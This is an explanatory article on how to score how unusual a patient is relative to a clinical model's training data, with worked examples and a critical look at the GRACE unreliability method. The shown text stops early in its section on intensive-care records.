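# Estimating how unusual a patient is, so that clinical AI can flag cases outside its training data

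## What it means for a patient to be unusual to a model

Clinical prediction models turn a patient's data into an estimate, such as the chance of dying within six months or the most likely diagnosis for a patch of skin. Most recent models are built by machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers (the model's parameters) until the outputs match the known outcomes in a collection of past cases (the training data). The finished model produces an output for anyone whose data fit the input format, including patients quite unlike those past cases, and the output often includes no warning. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, pointed out that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to withhold an answer when a prediction was uncertain.

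A rarity score estimates how unusual a case is relative to a model's training data, with higher values for more unusual cases. A system can use the score to attach a caution, hold back the prediction or pass the case to a clinician. Researchers call a case out-of-distribution (OOD) when the process that produced the training data would rarely or never have produced it. Good average performance is little protection against such cases. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi reports in MIT EECS's January 2026 article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model with the best average performance can be the worst one for 6 to 75 per cent of the data in a new setting.

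### Three meanings of "rare"

A patient may be called rare for having a disease that few people have, for showing a combination of findings that few patients share, or for being unlike the cases a model was trained on. A rarity score is meant to measure the third kind of rarity, and the first two don't predict it well.

Take someone with neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disorder that causes tumours along the nerves and affects roughly one person in 3,000. By any ordinary standard the disease is rare. Yet doctors have written about it a great deal, and in the data behind *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of automated rare-disease diagnosis, it supplies 405 of the 1,167 cases in a group spanning 81 diseases. For a model trained on a collection like that, this patient is well-trodden ground. (The study does not claim to separate the effect of a disease's prevalence from the effect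 of its fame, since nobody outside the companies that train large models can easily count how often a disease turned up in training.)

Whether an uncommon combination of disease and symptoms is also unfamiliar to a model depends on how much data the model was trained on. Suppose a man having a heart attack complains only of persistent hiccups. His disease is among the most common in the hospital, but his presentation is very odd. If one emergency visit in 10,000 looked like his, a training set of two million visits would include about 200 of them, which may be enough to learn from.

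The imaginary model in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* helps illustrate the third kind of patient. It predicts infection after knee replacement and was trained on records from a single private hospital. If that hospital took mostly healthy people, its records would contain no one like a knee patient with diabetes and failing kidneys, though a public hospital treats such patients every week. A case can also be unusual because of the hospital rather than the patient. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* describes how a model trained only on images from one large cancer centre may fail at a community hospital because the scanners, contrast protocols and local disease rates differ.

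The fourth combination is a rare disease that looks ordinary. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, 2025) gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that can produce the chest pain, electrocardiogram changes and raised troponin of a heart attack while the coronary arteries stay open. If a model receives only those three findings, no rarity score computed from them can flag the patient, because they look the same as in an ordinary heart attack.

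*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of cases that come from a different process. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer is still one of the model's possible outputs, so the model may still be correct. This can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner. Under semantic shift, the model cannot be correct because the right answer is not among its possible outputs, as when a model that classifies skin diseases is given a case of one it was not trained to recognize.

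### Four ways to compute a score

Surveys such as the one in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) group the methods by what they measure. Some use the model's own confidence, which is a different quantity from rarity. The others measure density, distance or reconstruction error.

The most direct approach is to estimate the probability density of the training data, a function p(x) that is high where past cases are concentrated and low where they are sparse. The rarity score is then −log p(x), and a cut-off can mark, for example, the least dense region that holds 5 per cent of cases. Atypicality, a rarity score based on how improbable an input or its class is, belongs to this family. The approach works roughly as expected with two or three measurements but gives strange results with hundreds. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly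 Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) illustrates this with the standard example of a bell-shaped distribution in D independent dimensions. The density peaks at the centre, but most cases lie about √D standard deviations away, so with a hundred measurements the usual patient is about ten standard deviations from the centre. A patient who was exactly average on all hundred would have the highest density, yet such a patient would almost never appear. *FORTE* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) therefore bases its detector on typicality, which is how closely a case's density matches the densities of real samples.

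Mahalanobis distance is simpler and probably the best known score in the field. It measures how far a case lies from the average training case, adjusted for how much each feature varies and how features move together:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the patient's list of values, μ is the average over the training cases, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives less weight to differences in directions where patients vary a lot and more weight where they vary little. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the square of the number of standard deviations between the patient and the mean.

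In an invented example, two blood values tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, and both are standardised so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For values a and b, the formula becomes (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36. A patient at (+1.5, +1.5) has a squared distance, D², of (2.25 − 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 2.5. If the values follow a normal distribution, the share of patients with a larger squared distance is e^(−D²/2), here about 29 per cent, so this patient is unremarkable. A patient at (+1.5, −1.5) has a squared distance of (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5, which about 1 patient in 77,000 exceeds. Yet about 13 per cent of people lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on any one test, and a doctor who checked each of this patient's results against its own reference range would find both normal.

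The figure of 1 in 77,000 assumes a normal distribution, but real laboratory values have longer tails, so people who use the method in practice take the cut-off from the training data instead. *Assessing Model Applicability*, an online tutorial for clinical laboratories, computes the distance for a routine blood panel and flags anything beyond the 99.9th percentile of the training cases. The most extreme panel it finds has a sodium of 83, a potassium of 1.7, a calcium of 5 and a glucose of 1,500, which looks more like a contaminated specimen than a patient's true values. Many flagged cases will be errors in the data. The tutorial's code also contains an error that shows why the inverse matters. It passes the covariance matrix to R's distance function with a setting meant for matrices already inverted, so the program multiplies by Σ instead of Σ⁻¹. In the two-value example above, this would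 give the first patient 8.1 and the second 0.9, and the wrong patient would be flagged.

A single average also works poorly when the training data form clusters. If a model is trained half on newborns and half on ninety-year-olds, the average age is about forty-five, so a forty-five-year-old patient has an age distance of zero even though the data include no one of that age. For classifiers, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the usual fix, which is to compute an average and covariance for each class and measure the case's distance to the nearest class. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids averages by measuring how far the new case is from the most similar training case, or from the tenth or fiftieth most similar. By this measure, the forty-five-year-old is far from all the training data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes this simple measure as achieving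 state-of-the-art results in detecting OOD images. However, the hospital must keep the training cases, or at least a numerical summary of each, and search them for every new patient.

Reconstruction error scores a case's rarity by how poorly an autoencoder rebuilds it. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress each training case into fewer numbers and then rebuild the case from them. It learns a compression that suits the training data, so it should rebuild a different kind of case less accurately. *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, 2017) tested this on photographs of the retina. Its disease detector summarised each image in 512 numbers, which the autoencoder compressed to 32 and expanded again. Errors were clearly larger for everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, than for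 retinal images. Retinal images from a second source, Messidor, had only slightly larger errors than those from the source used in training. That ordering is sensible, but distinguishing retinas from household objects is a very easy test.

### The answer depends on the features

All these scores describe a position in some space of measurements. The choice of space is partly arbitrary, but it can change which of two patients looks more unusual. Suppose the natural logarithm of a blood marker follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the marker is 0.2 in one patient and 2 in another. If the laboratory records the logarithm, the density at the second patient's value is about 2.9 times that at the first, so the first patient looks rarer. If it records the raw value, which contains the same information, the density at the first patient's value is about 3.5 times that at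 the second, so the second patient looks rarer.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this is general. When an invertible function f re-expresses the data, the density at each point changes by a factor that depends on how much f stretches the space there:

p(f(x)) = p(x) · |∂f/∂x|⁻¹

One can choose an invertible transformation f of the patient data that makes all cases equally dense, or that reverses the density ranking of any set of cases. Le Lan and Dinh stress that this happens even with a perfect estimate of the density, so more data will not fix it. The distance scores have a milder form of the same weakness. Mahalanobis distance stays the same when units change, because the covariance matrix changes along with the values, but it can change when values are replaced by their logarithms. Ordinary nearest-neighbour distance depends even on the units. If height is recorded in millimetres and weight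 in tonnes, height determines almost all of the distance. Deciding which differences between patients matter requires medical knowledge that no formula provides.

For images and free text, the score uses an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents an input internally, rather than features picked by hand. An embedding keeps information that helped with the training task and may discard the rest. Li and colleagues trained a small image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not rewarded the network for telling cats from dogs, and the two overlapped heavily in its embedding. Using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

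AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two unusual patients score 7 and 3 and three ordinary ones score 5, 2 and 1. The unusual patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one unusual and one ordinary patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The network's rarity score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

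Larger models make unfamiliar cases easier to detect, but progress is slow. Li and colleagues tested this with a detector trained on examples of the very images it had to catch, an advantage a real detector would not have. On a hard test set, even the largest model they tried, pre-trained on internet-scale data, left more than 5 per cent of error that no score computed from its embedding could remove. They also found that keeping only the most useful directions in the embedding raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over ten percentage points on average, but those directions differed between kinds of unfamiliar image, so nobody could choose them in advance. The training method also matters. *Don't Collapse Your Features* argues that CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls cases of the same class towards one point, makes unfamiliar cases harder to detect. By the same logic, a chest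 X-ray model trained only to find pneumonia might have no trace of a broken rib in its embedding, and any score built on that embedding would then rate a patient with a strange fracture as normal.

### Why models do badly on rare patients

The simplest reason predictions are less reliable for unusual patients is that they are based on few similar cases. If the true risk in some group is 20 per cent, an estimate from 10,000 patients will usually fall within one percentage point of it, but an estimate from 25 patients can easily fall anywhere from 4 to 36 per cent. Where there are no similar patients, the prediction depends on the shape the model assumes. A linear model, for example, extends its line into a region where nobody has checked that the relationship is still linear. Classical statistics partly accounts for this. Kompa and colleagues reproduce the textbook prediction interval for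 linear regression, which widens for unusual patients because it contains the term (x − x̄)², the squared distance between the new patient and the average one. This formula assumes that the straight line is right, and more complicated models have no equivalent.

A second explanation is that training usually minimises the average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions averaged over all training cases. If rare patients make up 1 per cent of the data, they get 1 per cent of the weight in that average. Azhir, Murphy and Estiri, physicians and researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, call the result the "average patient fallacy" and offer a mathematical argument for it. Their paper opens with the real case of a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after she took a short course of Bactrim, an antibiotic, for acne. The hospital's early-warning system never raised an alert. It had been trained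 mostly on lung failure caused by sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, and relied on signs she did not have, such as positive blood cultures.

In their model a share π of patients, well under 1 per cent, belongs to a rare group, and the rest to a common one. Training moves the parameters step by step along the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction and strength with which each case pushes on them. The central claim is that prevalence caps the push of the rare group:

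‖E_rare[∇L]‖ ≤ π/(1 − π) · ‖E_common[∇L]‖

If rare patients made up 1% of the training data (π = 0.01), they would have at most 1/99 as much influence on the model's parameters as the common patients. Azhir and colleagues, who call the model "a majority-phenotype machine", conclude from this that the trained parameters equal those the common group alone would have produced, plus a correction that vanishes as π approaches zero.

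The inequality is reasonable for the first steps of training but fails later. If 990 common patients and 10 rare ones each push with strength 1, the totals are 990 and 10, as claimed. If the model then learns the common patients well, so that each pushes with strength 0.01 while the rare ones push as before, the totals are 9.9 and 10. Training on the average loss can only settle where the two groups' pushes cancel, so the pushes must be equally strong or both zero. The cap therefore fails at the end of training, where the conclusion needs it, unless both pushes are zero. In that case, no small change to the parameters would help either group.

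A rigid model has to compromise between common and rare patients, and its predictions will mostly fit the common ones. Suppose common patients have a risk of 10 per cent and rare ones a risk of 50 per cent. If the rare patients' share is π = 0.01, a model that can predict only one number for everybody will predict 10.4 per cent, which is far too low for the rare group. Adding an input that marks the rare patients lets the model predict the correct risk for each group, whatever π is, provided it has enough rare patients to learn from. A flexible model can therefore fit common and rare cases at once, and most modern medical models are extremely flexible.

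*The Average Patient Fallacy* reports no experiment, but Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) studied a case close to the one Azhir and colleagues have in mind, in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*. In their simplest example, rarity slows learning but doesn't prevent it. The distance left to the best setting for a group shrinks by a factor of (1 − απ) at each step, where α is the step size and π is the group's share of the data. With α = 1 and π = 0.01, 37 per cent of the distance remains after 100 steps and under 1 per cent after 500. The delay was severe in larger tests. When they added about 10,000 new classes with five examples each to a standard set of handwritten digits, plain gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half of the data, while Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the step for each parameter,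 made progress on both halves. These results measure fit to the training data, so they are weak evidence about new patients, but they suggest that the neglect of rare cases depends on the training algorithm as well as on the average.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and counted errors on one class up to 256 times as heavily as errors on the other. The weights made a large difference early in training, but their effect almost disappeared after enough passes through the data, because a network that classifies every training image correctly no longer has to trade errors on one class against errors on the other. Some forms of regularisation, which keep a network from fitting the data too closely, restored part of the effect. These results weaken both the fallacy argument and the remedy Azhir and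 colleagues propose, which is to weight the loss by clinical importance. If a network can fit every training case anyway, heavier weights on rare patients may change very little.

Making a model more flexible does not solve the problem of rare patients, though. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) tested a linear model and a neural network on an artificial data set with one class much smaller than the other, and both models made all their mistakes on new cases from the smaller class. A model can easily fit the few rare cases in its training data and still struggle to predict new ones. Scarce data therefore seems a better explanation for these mistakes than a lack of flexibility.

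Some of the clinical examples in *The Average Patient Fallacy* fit its mathematics poorly. The lung-cancer mutation occurs in 10 to 15 per cent of Western patients with that type of cancer, and the rare retinal variants may make up 5 to 15 per cent, far above the 1 per cent that the argument assumes. The Bactrim patient fits the assumption better, but it is impossible to tell from one missed alert whether the cause was a badly weighted objective or a lack of training examples.

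The more practical part of the paper concerns reporting. Azhir and colleagues want developers to publish the gap in performance between common and rare cases. A summary from the same group, Massachusetts General Hospital's *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), gives the example of a model with 95 per cent accuracy on typical cases and 60 per cent on rare ones, an average that would hide a 35-point gap. To decide which conditions deserve such monitoring they propose a Rarity Index:

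Rarity Index = (1 / prevalence) × Clinical Utility Score

The second factor, the Clinical Utility Score, reflects mortality, how narrow the window for treatment is and what medicine might learn from the case. An index value above 100 would call for explicit monitoring, but the paper gives no scale for the Clinical Utility Score, so the threshold means little. If the score runs from 0 to 1, a condition that affects one person in 100,000 passes with a utility of just over 0.001. The index also ranks conditions whose prevalence is known, so despite its name it is not a rarity score in the sense used here. The system that failed to raise an alert was assessing a patient with no diagnosis.

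### Confidence far from the data

A model's own uncertainty is an unreliable substitute for a rarity score. Kompa and colleagues expect a model that locates organs on a scan to be highly uncertain about a patient with situs inversus, whose organs are mirrored. Some models may be, but the usual way of training does not guarantee it.

A model can give a more certain prediction for an unusual patient than for a typical one. For example, suppose a logistic regression, a model widely used to predict medical risk, sets the log-odds of disease equal to a blood marker minus 10, and the patients in its training data had marker values between 5 and 15. A patient with a value of 10 is typical, and the model predicts a risk of 50 per cent, the most uncertain prediction possible. A patient with a value of 40 is unlike anyone in the training data, but the log-odds are 30, so the predicted risk falls short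 of certainty by only about one part in ten trillion.

Large image models show the same pattern. Li and colleagues tested several confidence-based scores, with thresholds set so that 95 per cent of familiar images would pass. On average, over 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed. Familiar images that contained several objects, and so had more than one right label, received high uncertainty. The scores separated them from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In the retinal study by Leibig and colleagues, the network's uncertainty was lowest on average for the Messidor images, which came from outside its training source but were easier to diagnose. Its uncertainty was higher for new images from that source.

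A prediction can be uncertain for more than one reason. Some uncertainty comes from noise in the measurements or the disease, which more data would not remove, and some comes from not knowing the right parameters. To estimate uncertainty about the parameters, Kompa and colleagues trained 1,000 versions of a heart-disease model on resampled data and compared two patients. One had a risk of 55 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points across the versions, and the other had a risk of 65 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. They would ask for more information on the second patient before acting, which seems right. But this method measures how much predictions vary among models that share a form and a data source, and such models can give similar predictions for a patient unlike anyone in the data. Li and colleagues add that uncertainty about the parameters shrinks towards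 zero as the training data grow, even though there are still unfamiliar patients.

### Measuring whether a flag helps

A model can be right about an unusual patient and wrong about an ordinary one, so a flag needs separate tests for how well it finds unusual cases and how well it finds wrong predictions. The second task is called failure detection, and it covers all wrong predictions, whether or not the patient is unusual. AUROC can summarise performance on either task, depending on which cases count as positive, but a high AUROC for finding unusual cases does not guarantee good failure detection.

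AUROC also doesn't account for how common unusual patients are, which affects how many of the flags seen by ward staff are false. Suppose one patient in 1,000 is unlike the training data, and a method flags 95 per cent of such patients and 5 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 patients, it will raise about 51 flags, about 50 of them false.

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that prove correct. If it gives 1,000 patients a risk of 20 per cent each and 200 of them fall ill, it is well calibrated for the group as a whole. But those 200 could consist of 190 of the 980 common patients and 10 of the 20 rare ones. The model would then have predicted a 20 per cent risk for rare patients whose actual risk was 50 per cent, and this error would not show in the overall figure.

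Abstention means withholding a prediction, usually so that a clinician decides instead. One way to decide when to abstain is to assign a penalty to each outcome. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and 0.1 for an abstention, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds 10 per cent. This works only if the model estimates that chance accurately. It may not do so for rare patients, which is the practical reason for adding a rarity score to the decision.

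Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. (In conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers, coverage means how often the set contains the true one.) When Leibig and colleagues referred the most uncertain 20 per cent of their retinal images to a doctor, coverage fell to 80 per cent and selective accuracy rose from about 87 per cent to at least 90 per cent. This meant referring about 10,700 of the 53,576 test images. Referring the same number at random left accuracy at 87 per cent. Any flag should be compared with random referral, because some perform worse. For mild disease, the same group found that referral based on the network's ordinary confidence did worse than random referral until about 30 per cent of the images had been referred.

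## The GRACE cardiac risk score: flagging patients on whom two models disagree

Doctors use the GRACE score to estimate how likely a patient is to die after an acute coronary syndrome, which is a heart attack or another sudden shortage of blood to the heart. The score is named after the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events, which enrolled patients at 94 hospitals in 14 countries between 1999 and 2007. Doctors add up points for eight facts available soon after admission: age, heart rate, systolic blood pressure, creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), signs of heart failure, cardiac arrest, raised cardiac enzymes and a particular change on the electrocardiogram. A published chart converts the total into a probability of death.

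On average, GRACE works fairly well. The review *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* reports that the version for death within six months had a C-statistic, another name for AUROC, of 0.81 in the patients used to develop it and 0.75 in patients from elsewhere. *External validation of the GRACE risk score in patients with myocardial infarction* found a value of about 0.8 in Hungary. A doctor can't tell from these averages whether to believe the prediction for a particular patient. The doctor usually can't compare that patient with the ones used to develop GRACE either, because privacy rules restrict access to those patients' records.

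### Building a second estimate from summary statistics

Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, looked for a warning that would work without those records. They built a second estimate of each patient's risk from summary statistics of the patients behind GRACE, compared it with the GRACE prediction, and ranked patients by how much the two differed. Their first definition of unreliability is

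υ(x) = |P^G(y = 1 | x) − f(x)|

Here x is the patient's list of features, f(x) is the GRACE probability of death, and y = 1 means the patient died. P^G is the probability of death under the second model. If GRACE gives a patient 35 per cent and the second model gives 60 per cent, υ is 0.25.

The second model fits one multivariate normal distribution to the development patients who died and another to those who survived, using each group's averages and covariance matrix. A new patient whose features are more typical of the patients who died gets a higher risk. The only other number needed is the share of patients who died. With eight features, each group requires eight averages and 36 variances and covariances, so a registry could publish everything the method needs on one page without releasing any patient records.

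In practice Myers and colleagues used a related quantity that is easier to calculate:

U(x) = |P^G(y = 1 | ŷ) − ŷ|

where ŷ is the GRACE prediction, f(x). They drew a million imaginary patients from each of the two distributions, ran them all through GRACE, and counted how often each prediction came up in each group, in steps of a tenth of a percentage point. They then added more imaginary patients until the counts settled. Let β be the frequency of a given prediction among the imaginary deaths divided by its frequency among the imaginary survivors, and let π be the share of real patients who died. Bayes' rule then gives the second estimate:

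P^G(y = 1 | ŷ) = πβ / (πβ + 1 − π)

Suppose π is 0.075, GRACE gives a patient a 50 per cent risk, and that prediction is five times as common among the imaginary deaths as among the imaginary survivors. The second estimate is then 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.925), or 29 per cent, and U is 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21. The patient would be flagged, because the most unreliable 1 per cent of predictions in the study had U values above 0.11.

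With this shortcut, U depends on a patient's features only through the GRACE prediction, whereas υ uses all of them. Two patients with the same predicted risk therefore always get the same U, even if their features differ. U also averages the second model's predictions over everyone with the same GRACE prediction, which can hide disagreements. Suppose GRACE predicts a 30 per cent risk for two equally common types of patient, and the second model predicts 10 per cent for one type and 50 per cent for the other. υ is 0.2 for both types, but the second model's average is 30 per cent, so U is zero.

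The study's figures fit this reading. The second estimate had an AUROC of 0.8123, against 0.8124 for GRACE, as we would expect if it were little more than the GRACE prediction on a different scale. U therefore seems closer to a check on GRACE's calibration at each level of predicted risk than to a rarity score.

### What happened to the flagged patients

Myers and colleagues used 43,063 registry patients with complete data, of whom 7.15 per cent died within six months. They took the summary statistics from the 13,777 patients used to develop the original score, and tested the method on 100 random samples of the other 29,286, each containing a fifth of those patients.

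They first split the test patients in half by U. GRACE was well calibrated in the half with lower values, but in the other half it overestimated the risk of death and was worse at ranking patients. The difference in overall error was statistically significant but modest. They measured error with a normalised Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, divided by the value it would have if every patient were assigned their group's average risk. A score of 1 means the model does no better than predicting that average.

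GRACE performed much worse for the top 1 per cent. It underestimated their risk of death, and its normalised error was clearly higher and its AUROC clearly lower than for everyone else. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, the researchers' summary, describes performance in this group as "close to random guessing", while performance in the other 99 per cent matched earlier published results. Collin Stultz, the cardiologist and engineer who led the work, says in MIT News' *Technique reveals whether models of patient risk are accurate* that GRACE is "completely useless for those patients".

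According to MIT News, the models tended to work badly for patients who were older and had more cardiac risk factors. GRACE had rated most of the flagged patients high-risk, but it had also rated many unflagged patients high-risk. Myers and colleagues attribute the link between flags and high risk to the small number of deaths from which a model can learn what a high-risk patient looks like. But older people with several risk factors are not unusual in a cardiac registry. The average patient in this one was 66, a tenth were over 86, and 62 per cent had high blood pressure.

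The AUROC of about 0.5 among flagged patients is also weaker evidence against GRACE than it seems. Because U depends only on the GRACE prediction, the flagged patients must all come from certain ranges of predicted risk. If those ranges are narrow, patients within each range have similar predictions, so GRACE can do little to rank them. For example, if every prediction in a group lay between 50 and 51 per cent and half the patients died, the predictions would be almost perfectly calibrated, yet the AUROC would be close to 0.5 and the normalised Brier score close to 1. The underestimated risk is therefore better evidence of a fault in GRACE than the low AUROC.

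The top 1 per cent is also a small group, about 59 people in each sample of about 5,860 (a fifth of the test patients). The researchers ran t-tests across the 100 samples and report very small p-values, but these make the result look more certain than it is, because drawing more samples from the same patients would shrink the p-values further without adding any information.

Myers and colleagues also tested the trust score, an earlier method that, unlike U, needs the training records. The score is a patient's distance from training cases with the outcome the model did not predict, divided by the distance from cases with the outcome it did predict. A low score means the prediction may be unreliable. GRACE also underestimated risk in the 1 per cent of patients with the lowest trust scores, but its error and AUROC were similar to those in everyone else. This favours U, though perhaps by less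 than it appears, because the trust score can select patients from the whole range of GRACE predictions, which makes them easier for GRACE to rank.

Flagging 1 per cent of patients would give doctors little extra work, because they would need to seek further information only on those patients. But about 2,050 of the test patients died, and the top 1 per cent contains only about 293 people. Even if all of them had died, about 86 per cent of the deaths would have been among patients with no flag. The study does not report what share of GRACE's seriously wrong predictions the flag caught, which a test of failure detection would measure.

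### Does disagreement mean that a patient is rare?

*Toward Clinically Useful AI* concludes that patients with high unreliability scores are "not well represented in the dataset", because both estimates come from the same data and still differ. This would make disagreement an indirect measure of rarity, unlike a direct measure such as distance from the training cases.

The idea is attractive because two models that agree within their training data can disagree outside it. In an invented example, two risk curves fitted to patients aged 40 to 80 give a 60-year-old risks of 10 and 11 per cent, and a 95-year-old risks of 35 and 60 per cent. Many outcomes were recorded around age 60, so a curve far from 10 per cent there would fit badly. Neither curve was fitted to outcomes above age 80, so the risks at 95 depend on the shapes the modellers chose, and one curve might rise steadily while the other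 steepens with age. The 25-point gap correctly marks the 95-year-old as outside the data.

If both modellers had assumed that risk rises steadily with age, their models might have predicted risks of 35 and 36 per cent for the 95-year-old when the true risk was 70 per cent. The small gap would have been falsely reassuring. The models could also have differed by 25 points at age 60, where data are plentiful, if only one had used kidney function.

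Age is the only input here, so each predicted risk corresponds to a single age and U gives the same result as υ. With the eight inputs of GRACE, a 70-year-old in heart failure might have the same predicted risk as the 95-year-old, and U would flag both or neither.

There is good evidence that scarce data cause models to disagree. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) modelled death within 30 days of a heart attack in 40,830 patients, then refitted the model 500 times on resampled data. The refitted models' predictions differed from the original's by 0.28 percentage points on average, and a patient with an original risk of 20 per cent got predictions between about 15 and 25 per cent. With only 500 patients, the average difference rose to 2.3 points, and a patient at 20 per cent could get anything from about 0 to 80 per cent. AUROC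 did not reveal the problem, as it was 0.80 for the large data set and 0.82 for the small one. The experiment varied the size of the whole data set rather than the rarity of one patient, but the same reasoning should apply to patients with few similar cases in a large data set.

The reverse inference, from disagreement to scarce data, is much weaker. In *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019) used records on 3.8 million English patients. They started with a model that had the same inputs as QRISK2, a British calculator of the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. They then added risk factors, the calendar year and the region, and changed how they filled in missing values. Among women with a risk of 9 to 10 per cent under the first model, the middle 95 per cent had risks between 4.4 and 16.3 per cent under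 the last model, even though all the models had a C-statistic of 0.86 or 0.87. These women were not rare in any useful sense. The largest source of disagreement was whether a model included the fall in cardiovascular disease over time.

*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared 19 prediction techniques on 3.6 million patients and found the same pattern. Patients with a risk of about 10 per cent under QRISK3, the next version of the calculator, had risks of 2.9 to 9.2 per cent under a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and 2.4 to 7.2 per cent under a neural network. Part of this gap arose because some models mistakenly counted patients who had left the records early as having stayed healthy, which made those models' predictions too low. A flag based on disagreement would have usefully picked up this mistake, but it would not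 have shown whether the patient was unusual.

Models can also agree and all be wrong. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of several networks on medical images, changing only the random starting values of the last layer. The share of test images on which at least one copy disagreed with the others ranged from 1.2 per cent, for one network on blood cells, to 50 per cent, for another on breast ultrasound. On some other images, all the copies gave the same wrong answer. The researchers then grouped two, five or ten copies and accepted an answer only when all the copies in the group agreed. This generally raised accuracy on the images that received an answer, but some errors on chest X-rays remained because every copy made them.

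The experiment shows that agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, but its test images came from the same collections as the training images, so it does not show what happens far from the training data. *Know Your Limits* (2020) covers that case for classifiers built from ReLU units, a standard component of neural networks. Under mild assumptions, the uncertainty of these classifiers settles at a fixed level as inputs move away from the training data. Like the logistic regression in the earlier blood-marker example, they can assign almost all the probability to one answer in very unfamiliar cases, so two such networks could easily agree and both be wrong.

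Myers and colleagues accept that a low U does not guarantee a good prediction. If the features in a risk score do not separate the patients who will die from those who will survive, the two estimates can agree and both be poor. This can affect large groups. Women made up about a third of the registry patients, and *Machine learning redevelopment of GRACE, ACEF, and TIMI scores for 6-month mortality* describes earlier work in which GRACE 2.0, a later version of the score, often underestimated the risk of death in hospital for women with one common type of heart attack. Sex is not among the eight inputs, and a woman and a man with the same GRACE prediction get the same U, so U could not have distinguished them.

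### Other risk scores and later tests

The method can in principle be applied to any model that outputs a probability. In the 2020 study, Myers and colleagues also applied it to their own model, which they trained to predict stroke in hospital after an acute coronary syndrome using 198 features from the first day. The results were in the same direction as for GRACE. Among the 1 per cent of patients with the highest U, the model underestimated the risk and ranked them less well, although the increase in error was not statistically significant. The trust score did badly, as the model had lower error and a higher AUROC for the patients rated least trustworthy than for the rest.

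The stroke result is very weak evidence, however. Only 85 of the 16,618 patients had a stroke, and the researchers drew only three test samples. The top 1 per cent of each sample contained at most 33 people. If their risk was about 3 per cent, the highest the model predicted, we would expect one stroke among them. Even if the true risk was several times higher, the AUROC would depend on only a few patients who had strokes.

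The stroke patients also came from the GRACE registry, so neither test shows how the unreliability score performs on patients from another source. Myers's doctoral thesis, *Developing clinically useful risk stratification models* (2020), also demonstrates the method on GRACE data. *Machine learning models' assessment* uses 1,544 patients from a Portuguese hospital to assess how far the GRACE model as a whole can be trusted, but it does not test the Myers score. Published tests of the score appear to be limited to the one registry, so it is an early result rather than an established tool. In 2020 the researchers told MIT News that they were designing an interface to show doctors whether a given patient's GRACE score was reliable. Since U depends only on the GRACE prediction, a printed list of the predictions to distrust would give doctors the same information.

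## Intensive-care records: which scores notice unfamiliar patients

Staff in an intensive care unit (ICU) record a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood tests many times a day, so a rarity score there can draw on the whole record, whereas the score for GRACE predictions used only the predicted risk. To test a rarity score, researchers need patients who are certainly unfamiliar to the model, and they usually get them by withholding a group from training. For example, they might train the model and the score on everyone except patients admitted for planned surgery. They then compute the score for the withheld group and for a test set of familiar patients who were also left out of training, and use AUROC to measure how well the score separates the two. Researchers can also use patients from another hospital, or corrupt some values in familiar patients' records.

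Much of this work uses two public collections. MIMIC contains records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and eICU contains records from many hospitals across the United States.

### Model confidence on withheld patients

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran all three kinds of test. Their models used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict whether an adult would die in hospital. The data covered 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU. They summarised 14 measurements, such as heart rate, glucose and blood pH, with six statistics over each of seven time periods, which gave 588 features per patient. Ordinary neural networks predicted death with an AUROC of about 0.85 in both collections.

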